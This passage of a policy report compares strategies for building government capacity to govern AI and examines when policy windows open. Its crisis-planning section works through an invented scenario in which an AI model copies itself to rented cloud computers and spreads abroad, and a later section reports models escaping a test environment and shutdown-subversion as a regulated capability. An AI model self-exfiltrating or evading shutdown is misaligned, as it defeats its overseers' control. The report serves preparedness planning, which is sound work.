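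The US government has since adopted a version of the idea. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the federal personnel office 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. Mahmood had proposed a part-time Tech Force Reserve three months earlier.

A reserve that rests on a presidential memorandum is insecure, because a later president could rescind it, just as this memorandum rescinded an earlier president's memorandum on AI and national security. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* therefore proposes writing a reserve of cleared experts into the annual defence authorisation act. IAPS also prefers legislation, partly because only Congress can offer more flexible pay.

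The most serious objection to these reserves is that many of their members would work for the companies the government is supposed to oversee. Many employees hold shares in their companies, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. IAPS recognises the problem but replies that reservists would mostly do short technical tasks and would not make policy. It suggests keeping them away from sensitive decisions, limiting how long they serve and telling Congress when agencies use them.

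These safeguards would work well in some crises. A Google engineer could help defend a power grid against an AI-assisted cyberattack without much conflict of interest. But if a company's own model had caused the damage, even technical work could affect the company's liability. Investigators would have to decide whether the model had acted unexpectedly or a customer had misused it, and the people who understood the model best would work for the company with the most to lose. Excluding them would remove the conflict of interest, but investigators would lose their expertise. Their employer might not release them anyway, since it would need them for its own response.

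A reserve therefore works best alongside permanent staff who can direct reservists and judge their conclusions. Similarly, IAPS says that agencies may not use contractors for crisis work unless they have enough in-house expertise to supervise them. Even a government that chose the cheaper option would need a small standing team.

### Working through one crisis

To recruit the right reservists, a government has to know what they would do. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that defence and disaster planners use. They take a wide range of crises and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, whereas most governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst ones. The paper defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing (the action) rented computers (the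 target).

For each capability in each crisis, raters answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the crisis create a need for it? Could a competent government provide it in time without specific preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then score the capability's effect from 1 (negligible) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis), and its side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm, such as harm that lasts years).

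One of their examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. The timeline and ratings below are invented to show how the method would apply to this case.

- **Hour 0:** The model copies itself to computers rented from one American cloud provider.
- **Hour 6:** Its developer notices and tells the government.
- **Hour 24:** The copy has opened more accounts with the same provider.
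- **Day 3:** Copies are running on providers in four countries.

To rate the capability to cut off the rented computers, the rater first finds the earliest point when the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and the action could reach its target. Hour 0 fails because nobody in government knows about the copy. Hour 6 meets all three conditions. The rater then scores the effect 3 because every copy is still with one provider, and side effects 2 because other customers might lose service.

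To test what a government could do without preparation, the rater uses a different moment, the last one before delay would make acting less effective or more damaging. Here that is hour 24, because by day 3 the copies have spread abroad. An unprepared government would therefore have to cut off the copy within 18 hours of hearing about it. In that time, officials would have to find someone with the legal power to give the order, reach the right person at the provider and identify every account. The rater judges that they could not, so this capability needs preparation.

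| Capability | First useful | Possible without preparation? | Response fails without it? | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the rented computers | Hour 6 | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Put one agency in charge | Hour 6 | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Act jointly with other governments | Day 3 | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Repair damaged infrastructure | Not needed | – | – | – | – |

The decision rule then determines which capabilities the government prepares. A "no-regret" rule accepts any capability that the crisis calls for if its effect is at least 2 and its side effects are no more than 2, so the first three pass. A rule that accepts only decisive action requires an effect of 3, so only the cut-off passes. Planners repeat the exercise for every crisis and calculate how often each capability passes.

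Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot assessing 13 capabilities in scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were near the top under most ranking rules. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment was decisive in 32 per cent. Raters judged that all but one of the capabilities would usually need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once, which suggests that a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

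These results are weak evidence. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were members of the research team. A single rater would need to assess 1,820 pairs to cover all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios. The finding about 12 of the 13 is also partly due to the definition of a necessary capability, which includes anything that other essential measures depend on. Mengesha and colleagues say that they treat the rankings as tentative, and the pilot is more useful as a demonstration of the method.

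The method is partly an answer to the objection that crisis plans fit the last crisis. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not cover a disease that people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials drew from them. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing three yes-or-no features for each type of threat and looking for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has improved itself.

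Somebody still has to choose the features, so this makes the planners' bias visible without removing it. The objection is strongest against detailed scripts for a particular disaster, and weaker against general preparations such as naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking that its staff have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues recommend both of these preparations, and neither costs much. But a government can't use their method to decide when to start on the more expensive capabilities, because the method deliberately leaves out how likely each crisis is.

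### Accepting the harm

The moral objection to this strategy is that people would have to suffer before governments acted. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer agreement without a crisis. They can also reply that preparing for a disaster doesn't make one more likely, just as hospitals don't cause major accidents by training for them.

Some disasters might leave nobody able to use the plans. A treaty adopted after a catastrophe is useful only if society can recover and governments can still control the technology. The strategy therefore depends on a survivable shock that is still large enough to overcome political resistance. Like Leicht's advice to build institutes first, the strategy is less persuasive if AI risks rise abruptly.

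The premise that major change needs a shock is also more convincing for treaties than for national laws. California's SB 53 passed without an AI catastrophe, and New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced AI, takes effect in January 2027. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that laws requiring companies to report incidents depend on somebody in government being able to act on the reports. Crisis plans could supply that missing capacity even if the expected shock never came. Drafting dormant treaties is riskier, because it leaves advocates less time for bills that legislatures might pass this year.

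## The case for passing the law first, and the case for waiting

Some advocates would put those bills ahead of both hiring and crisis planning. They want the law passed while the policy window is open and staff hired afterwards, because a statute stays in force after the willingness to pass one disappears. Another group, mostly on the free-market right, also rejects hiring first, but because it wants government to do less. It would leave AI to existing regulators, courts and markets until people understand the harms better, since a new agency might entrench rules written too early.

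### Why the mandate might come first

"The window to get AI policy right is closing," said Rep. Scott Peters, a Democrat, in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office about a bill they both sponsored. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, rather than the states, should act decisively now because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

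One argument for legislating before hiring is that a legal mandate helps an agency get money for staff. An office with no legal duties can give a finance ministry few reasons to fund inspectors. Once a law requires inspections, unfilled posts delay companies that need a decision, and those companies may lobby for the agency to get more funding. American drug makers have paid fees since 1992 to fund the officials who review their products, largely because slow reviews were costing them more than the fees would.

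Even after the US Congress passes a law authorising spending on a new body, it must pass a separate appropriation to provide the money. Passing the law first can also fix the body's size before anyone knows its workload. When a House committee debated Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, into law, he called the funding level insufficient and tried to raise it to $100 million a year. According to Roll Call, he withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also tried to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, but House Science Committee records show that he withdrew that amendment too.

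Fast AI progress also strengthens the case for passing the law first. Suppose that a rushed law would do a share v of the good that a better law would do later, and that q is the probability of getting another window in time to pass the better one. Legislating now is the better choice if v is greater than q. If the rushed law is 60 per cent as good and another window is 80 per cent likely, it is better to wait. If fast progress cuts that probability to 40 per cent, it is better to legislate now. People who agree about how bad a bill is can therefore still disagree about whether to vote for it, because they differ on how likely another window is. This comparison omits the important possibility that a bad law will make a good one harder to pass.

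### The EU AI Act

The European Union is the largest test of this approach. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages over the next three years. The Commission did some of the staffing before the Act took effect. In January 2024 it decided to set up an AI Office, which began work that June, mostly with people from an existing directorate. It planned for more than 140 staff and reported more than 125 during 2025. Only two of the office's five original units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, dealt mainly with the Act. The others worked on matters such as robotics research and innovation.

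| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for developers of general-purpose models | May 2025 | The Commission published it in July 2025 |
| Duties on those developers | August 2025 | They began on time |
| Member states name their national authorities | August 2025 | Many were late |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Standards bodies had not finished by the end of 2025 |
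| Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2026 | Negotiators agreed to move them to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery | August 2027 | Negotiators agreed to move them to August 2028 |

Italy passed the law naming its authorities in September 2025. The German cabinet approved a bill to name the country's main authority in February 2026, six months after the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, citing delays in naming authorities and missing standards. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

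A single office in Brussels had to prepare the duties that began on time, with independent experts leading the drafting of the code. The high-risk rules depended on 27 governments and on standards bodies that the Commission did not control. So the Act created posts but could not make everyone fill them on schedule, and the parts of the law that needed the most people in the most places were delayed the most.

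Missing capacity was probably not the only cause of the delay. Companies and the US government had also pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, and politicians who already wanted a delay could cite the late standards as a respectable reason for it. The EU might still have postponed some of the rules even with every inspector in place.

Spain's experience is more encouraging for people who would hire first. Its government established an AI supervision agency by decree in August 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. But supporters of passing the law first can also cite Spain, because the coming European law gave the government a reason to create the agency. A credible promise of a mandate may be enough to start hiring, at least in governments that want to be early.

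### Chief AI officers

The United States tried a quicker kind of mandate, an executive order. President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 told the White House budget office to require federal agencies to name chief AI officers. The office issued its memorandum on 28 March 2024 and gave agencies 60 days, until 27 May. That deadline fell seven months after the order, far sooner than a legislature could found an agency.

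The memorandum made this possible by letting agencies choose an existing official who knew enough about AI. The Department of Homeland Security gave the role to its chief information officer, the Department of Veterans Affairs to its chief technology officer, and NASA and the State Department to their chief data officers. At least four of the 24 major agencies therefore chose someone who already held another post, and the full number was probably much higher.

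A chief information officer who takes on the second role already has a budget, a staff and a seat at the right meetings, which a newcomer might spend a year acquiring. But the government gained less expertise than you would expect from the number of new titles, and a memorandum can't appropriate money for deputies. The case is also an imperfect guide to regulating developers, because the officers' main job was to manage their own agencies' use of AI. It shows, however, that a deadline gets posts filled on paper quickly, and that anyone judging a mandate by its first year should count the people who are new to government or to the subject.

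### Proposals before the 2027 Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of the US Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Bills from the old Congress lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The proposals differ most in the kind of body they would create.

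The most ambitious is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of scientific advisers. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting commands to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligent system. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before building advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

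The bill takes an unusual approach to lead time: it would pause advanced AI development until the department was running and had issued clear rules. If the department took as long to staff as the invented inspectorate in the first part of this report, the pause would last at least 22 months after the vote. This removes the danger of regulators falling behind domestic developers, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the hiring. The Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary, and an administration could end it early by declaring a half-staffed department ready. Developers abroad would continue unless their governments agreed to stop, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a domestic pause without such an agreement.

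In the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. A narrower bill might win Republican votes, but the government would still need people who could tell when a company was breaking it. A separate House bill, the *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), also proposes a new department.

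Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI companies. Other proposals would build on existing bodies. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would set safety standards for the most advanced models, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. National security experts in government might test whether models help with biological weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell's staff had not yet decided how to enforce the plan.

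Rep. Jay Obernolte has produced the most detailed plan for funding capacity. His June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would put CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and auditors. His office says in its section-by-section summary that CAISI could pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale. It would also license private auditors to check large developers. Those developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

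In exchange, the draft would block state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. If CAISI took most of that time to hire its experts, states would be unable to act while the federal government was not yet ready to. Obernolte's narrower bills take up some of the draft's provisions separately. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre, and the FRONTIER Act would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on AI research. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

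Some people who think Congress is running out of time still do not want it to choose an institution immediately. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, considers Congress unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members to work out what government's role should be. Some measures, such as independent reviewers inside AI companies, would go ahead at once. Baird's precedents are the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 11 September commission also shows how long this approach can take. Congress created it in November 2002, it reported in July 2004, and the main law based on its findings passed that December, more than three years after the attacks. An AI commission on the same timetable would report in the second half of 2028.

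President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James quoted by AsiaOne, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He also thinks Democrats could attach AI measures to bills Congress must pass every year, which would work much better for a clause about CAISI's budget than for a new cabinet department.

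### Why governments might wait

People who would wait generally still want government to do something. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules that could stifle a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. He argued that if the administration responded to today's models with strict rules, it would probably write even stricter ones when more powerful models arrived.

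Those who favor waiting would rely first on existing law. In testimony to Congress, Adam Thierer, a long-standing advocate of light regulation, said that governments already have many tools for dealing with AI harms. A company that lies about its chatbot can face a fraud case, and a bank that uses AI to discriminate is still breaking lending law. Legislators could fill gaps with rules that apply to every technology. Courts see a real injury before they decide a case, so they have less need to guess which harms will matter.

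The second part is expertise in particular industries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks vary enormously with its use. It compares having a single AI regulator to putting power generation and electric toasters under one rulebook. On this view, a medical regulator should judge an AI system that reads X-rays, since it already knows the harm a bad diagnosis can do. The White House also opposes a new AI rulemaking body. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators. That agreement may have little practical effect, since the European Union is a G20 member and already has an AI Office.

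The fear of entrenching mistakes comes from experience with earlier rules. The Cato Institute (2026) points to Europe's data protection law, which took effect before anyone had released a modern chatbot and later delayed the launch of several AI products there. Thierer says Europe's approach treats developers as guilty until proven innocent and falls hardest on small companies, which can least afford to comply. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024, then called a special session to fix it and asked Congress to override it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

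Opponents can point to a more current example, the Sanders and Casar bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can already do this. Their summary also defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say the best models today already do. ITIF (2026), a think tank that promotes innovation, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" because of what those advances could do for medicine, science and the cost of living. If the bill passed as written, a new department might spend its first years arguing about whether products in daily use were legal.

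Cato is open to some legislation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the varying state laws. After the elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argued that the threat of a presidential veto created an opening for a light law that addressed the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. So Cato also sees a policy window, and would use it to pass a modest law before a less friendly president takes office. This is a risk for people who want more regulation, because stronger rules could be harder to pass after a light federal law has overridden the states than if there were no federal law.

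### How each side replies

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, dispute that relying on existing law is a light touch. They say that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they handle new technologies with laws written for other purposes, much as programmers build up "technical debt", the growing problems that come from building on hasty fixes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Even a company that dislikes regulation might well prefer a published rule and a right of appeal to restrictions like these.

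Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection, and they doubt that industry can regulate itself without one. Several technology executives have praised the idea of an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

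Supporters of waiting also have trouble knowing when to stop. They want to act once the harms are better known, but AI companies hold much of the evidence, and courts learn about an injury only when somebody sues, which is too late to be much use against a catastrophic harm. Relying on medical and banking regulators also requires governance capacity, spread over more agencies, because each would need people who can test AI systems. The most consistent version of waiting would therefore include reporting duties and a testing team, which brings it close to Winter and Bullock's radical optionality. Thierer and Cato could still object, as Bullock expected libertarians to, that such a team would go beyond monitoring.

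Supporters of early law can partly answer the fear of entrenchment by pointing out that legislatures can correct mistakes. The EU and Colorado both postponed rules they weren't ready to apply, and Obernolte's draft would make its block on state laws expire automatically. But both postponements took another round of legislation, and companies had already spent time preparing for the original dates. Postponing a rule is also much easier than replacing a badly designed agency, which has staff, allies in the legislature and a reason to defend itself.

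### How the four views compare

Much of the disagreement among supporters of the four strategies is about four factual questions. Few supporters answer all four directly, so some of the answers below are inferred from their arguments.

| View | Can anyone foresee policy windows? | How long does capacity take to build? | Does preparation change what governments enact? | Does early capacity last? |
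|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build standing capacity first | Not well enough to time the hiring, so start now | Years, which may be longer than the warning | Yes, analysts make hasty and harsh laws less likely | Yes, if a statute protects it and its duties stay flexible |
| Prepare crisis plans and reserves | Only roughly: a shock will open one, at an unknown date | Too long to begin in a crisis, but a reserve could start in days | Yes, officials reach for drafts and people they already know | Plans and reserves cost less to renew than a permanent staff |
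| Pass the law first | One is open now, and there may not be another | Long, but legal duties and deadlines speed it up | A finished bill does, while extra staff matter less | Only with a mandate behind it |
| Wait | There is little need to, since clear harms will prompt action | Existing agencies and courts already have much of it | Yes, perhaps for the worse, by making premature rules more likely | Too well, because agencies outlive the reasons for creating them |

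## Can policy windows be foreseen?

The four strategies need different forecasts. A government that builds standing capacity only has to believe that a policy window will open at some point while its staff are still useful. Advocates who want to pass a law need to know roughly when, so that they can have a draft and some votes ready. People who write crisis plans care less about the date but have to guess which policies will be possible, since a draft treaty on biological weapons would be little use after a failure at an AI provider.

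We can be confident that a policy window will open without knowing when it will open or which bills it will suit. Suppose that windows for AI policy open at random, once every two years on average. The chance that at least one opens in the next four years is 1 − e^(−4/2), or 86 per cent, but its timing is unpredictable, and after two years without a window the expected wait is still two years. If only a quarter of windows suit a particular bill, suitable windows open once every eight years on average, and the chance of one within four years falls to 1 − e^(−4/8), or 39 per cent. On these invented numbers, preparing a team that can work on many subjects is much safer than preparing a single bill.

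Real windows may be more regular than this. Kingdon thought many of them open on a schedule, and Howlett's study of the Canadian Parliament is the best-known attempt to test this.

### Howlett's four types

Howlett sorted windows by whether they begin in politics or with a problem, and by how much they depend on formal procedure. A routine window opens because of a scheduled event such as a budget. A discretionary window opens when a politician chooses to raise a subject, usually one that already worries the public. In a spillover window, an issue gets onto the agenda because a related issue is already there. A random window follows an accident or crisis. Howlett took from Kingdon the prediction that types of window that depend more on procedure occur more often and are easier to foresee.

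To test this, Howlett counted how often three pairs of issues came up in the House of Commons between 1977 and 1992: acid rain and nuclear power, Native affairs and the constitution, and drug abuse and capital punishment. Adding up the mentions in each 30-day period gave 183 observations per issue. Howlett then compared these totals with newspaper coverage, violent crime, unemployment and the dates of major political events.

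To test for random windows, Howlett used spectral analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how strong each one is. If mentions had no pattern, every wavelength would be about equally strong and the graph would be flat, but none of the six graphs was. Mentions of acid rain, for example, rose and fell over cycles of a year and half a year, and mentions of capital punishment over cycles of 30 months and five months. Howlett concluded that there was no evidence of random windows in these cases, though they might exist elsewhere.

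Howlett tested for discretionary windows by checking whether Parliament took up an issue after newspapers covered it or after crime or unemployment rose. He first removed the part of each series that its own past could predict, because two slow-moving series can look related when they are not. Only capital punishment clearly fitted the pattern, with parliamentary mentions following newspaper coverage by two months (a correlation of 0.336). Parliamentary mentions of drugs weakly followed the crime rate.

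The largest correlation in the study was for spillover, at 0.523 between Native and constitutional issues in the same month. The correlation for the environmental pair was only 0.103, and the social pair had no such link. The Constitution Act of 1982 makes the large figure less surprising, because it required the prime minister and provincial premiers to discuss Aboriginal rights at a conference. Howlett was probably sometimes counting one debate under two headings. Even so, an advocate could have read the requirement in the Act and prepared for the conference.

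Howlett found routine effects in all six issues. Every issue correlated with throne speeches, in which the government announces its programme, and most correlated with budgets and first ministers' conferences. Total mentions of the six issues also rose before and after elections. From this last result, Cairney suggested that planning for an election may be more sensible than planning for a random event.

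### What the Canadian cycles measure

The finding that there are no random windows is the weakest of these. The graph is flat only if each month's mentions are independent of the previous month's, but politicians may discuss an air crash for months. In Howlett's data, the correlation between one month's mentions and the next averaged 0.43. If crises struck entirely at random, but 43 per cent of the extra attention carried over from each month to the next, the slowest waves would be (1.43 / 0.57)², or about six times, as strong as the fastest. The graph would then slope steeply, which under Howlett's test is evidence against random windows.

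The sharper peaks may come from the parliamentary calendar. The House takes a long break every summer and another at Christmas, and members can't raise issues in debate during those breaks. A gap that recurs every year produces a 12-month cycle, and usually shorter ones that divide evenly into it, at six, four and three months. Eight of the 11 cycles that Howlett reported for the six issues last 12, six or four months. Howlett allowed for periods when the House wasn't sitting when measuring the effects of elections and throne speeches, but the spectral analysis used mentions per 30 days. Using mentions per sitting day would have helped to separate political interest from the effects of the calendar.

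The routine effects are also weaker than they first appear. Howlett counted correlations above 0.072, and 15 of the 18 between issues and scheduled events exceeded that threshold. With 183 observations, the usual 5 per cent significance test requires a correlation of about 0.15 (2/√183). Only seven of the 18 pass, and none of those concerns drugs. Scheduled events probably did affect what Parliament discussed, but even the largest correlation, 0.272 between the constitution and first ministers' conferences, accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation.

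Soroka's *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited* (1999) criticised Howlett's data, statistics and reading of the theories, and argued that the theories had empirical problems of their own. One objection, summarised in Teyssier's *Retour sur l'arbitrage religieux* (2006), was that Howlett had not separated public opinion from media coverage. This is a problem for the discretionary test because newspapers can campaign on subjects their readers don't care about and ignore subjects their readers worry about.

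Soroka also pointed out that the four types overlap. Howlett (1999) replied in *Rejoinder to Stuart Soroka* that the types were regions of a spectrum, so some overlap was to be expected, and that the original articles were not meant to be definitive. This is a reasonable defence of the typology, but Howlett's main prediction was that some types occur more often than others, and types that blend into each other are hard to count.

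A more basic problem is that mentions may not measure policy windows. An opposition member can raise acid rain every week without bringing a law any closer, and a cabinet can settle a matter that Parliament has hardly discussed. Soroka, in *Agenda-setting dynamics in Canada* (2000), later tracked eight issues through parliamentary questions, committees, throne speeches, spending and legislation. He found that these measures were only loosely related and concluded that no single one was adequate. Howlett acknowledged a similar gap, noting that earlier researchers had found little sign of political cycles in government spending or employment. The Canadian test therefore provides some evidence about when politicians discuss an issue, but little about when they can act on it.

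Even a routine window, such as an election, may not have a known date. In 1980, Canadian prime ministers could call an election at any time within a five-year limit. That February's election came only nine months after the previous one because the government unexpectedly lost a budget vote.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Howlett made a prediction that could fail, which most users of Kingdon's theory have not done. Cairney cites a review by Jones and colleagues (2016), which found 311 studies from 2000 to 2014 that applied the theory, covering at least 65 countries. Cairney says most of them applied it superficially and struggled to connect its concepts to their evidence. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) looked more closely at a representative set of studies because few people had tried to assess the theory as a whole. Since the studies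 share so little method, the theory's popularity is poor evidence that it can forecast anything.

The theory is easy to apply after the event. A researcher can look back at a bill and find a problem, a proposal and a political motive if it passed, or conclude that one of them was missing if it failed. The list of possible triggers is also very long. Signé notes that a newly appointed judge or an argument between political parties could set off the politics stream. Such events happen most weeks, usually without opening a window.

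Some findings also point in opposite directions. Kingdon expected proposals to survive only if specialists thought they would work. Cairney describes a Chinese case, published by Zhu in 2008, in which a proposal may have benefited from being technically infeasible. The bureaucracy couldn't handle the proposal routinely, so it drew attention from senior officials and the public. If both patterns occur, the theory is of little use to advocates unless they know whether feasibility will help or hurt their proposal.

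Herweg and colleagues propose a more testable version, in which politicians pay attention to a problem when it threatens their re-election. They become receptive to a solution when it is popular with the public and important interest groups, or when the governing party has a reputation for competence in the field and an ideological commitment to the approach. An analyst could check each of these conditions today from polls, manifestos and lobbying records. The results would give a fair idea of what a particular government might agree to after an AI accident, though they wouldn't predict when one will happen.

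### Surfers and Poseidon

Advocates who can open a policy window themselves have less need to predict one. Cairney contrasts Kingdon's surfers, who wait for a wave, with Poseidon, who could move the sea, and finds that advocates have more scope to create their own opportunities in small political systems. Cairney's examples include a Canadian municipality, where an advocate secured about $100,000 for emergency management, and Texas schools policy, where the same people helped define problems, design solutions and handle the politics.

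Cairney calls the research on this patchy, and case studies probably exaggerate it because researchers seldom write about local campaigners who got nowhere. In one case Cairney studied, Scottish campaigners won a ban on smoking in public places partly by presenting it as a public health issue, which the Scottish Parliament controlled, rather than a workplace safety issue, which the UK Parliament controlled. Cairney first described this as one of potentially many such moves, but saw no others in the next ten years.

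AI policy windows are easier to foresee in California than in Washington. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year. Newsom's request for advice had given Wiener a good idea of when the next window might open and what the governor would accept.

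AI companies choose when to release a model and, in many cases, when to disclose that something has gone wrong. They can't choose how the public will react, and a disclosure meant to reassure people may alarm them. But a company's staff can know weeks or months ahead about news that might open a policy window. Governments with early access to models would get some of that warning too.

### AI windows since 2022

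It is easier to study what kinds of events draw officials' attention to AI than when they will happen. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020, and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. About 96 per cent of the focusing events were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances, victories in games, military rivalry and warnings from experts. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although 57 discussed ethics. Many scandals had occurred that the documents could have cited, including wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and deaths in self-driving car crashes.

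Schiff coded the documents alone, used a broader definition of focusing event than Birkland's, and studied mainly the executive branch. The documents also predate ChatGPT. Even so, a technical advance opened the next policy window, so someone waiting in 2020 for a scandal to open it would have been watching for the wrong thing.

The table classifies five events that opened a window, or might have, by the nearest of Howlett's types.

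| Event | Date | What drew attention | Nearest type | Date known in advance? | Subject foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A product launch | Random | No | Partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | A model's hacking ability | Random, though a company chose the date | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's escaped models | July 2026 | A safety incident | Random | No | Yes |
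| Resignations from AI companies | September to October 2026 | Warnings from departing staff | None fits well | No | Yes |
| US midterm elections | 3 November 2026 | A change of party control | Routine | Yes | Partly |

Specialists could have expected something like ChatGPT, because OpenAI had sold developers access to earlier models of the same family since 2020, but hardly anyone expected a chatbot to make AI a subject for heads of government. In the United States, the main federal response, President Biden's executive order, came 11 months after the launch. Eleven months is long enough to write a serious proposal, though not to build an agency, so Kingdon's claim that it is too late to start drafting once a window opens needs some qualification. The launch also spilled over into European legislation that was already well under way. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained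 no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states had begun to discuss some before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have expected such a model around November. An error of seven months hardly matters to a government that needs years to build a testing team, though it would be serious for a campaigner planning a press conference.

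Over the next four months, the US government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models, ordered the creation of an expert reserve and finalised its voluntary testing framework. The timing does not prove that Mythos caused any of these actions. If it did, the window favoured measures that the executive could take without Congress, and advocates who had prepared only a bill would have had little to offer.

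In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, a danger that safety researchers had described for years. It is hard to say whether the disclosure opened a separate policy window, because Washington was already responding to the spring's events.

The resignations are even harder to classify, because they were deliberate acts, like those that open a discretionary window, but by people outside politics. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged. Howlett also measured attention, but attention doesn't show that governments could now adopt policies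 they couldn't adopt in August.

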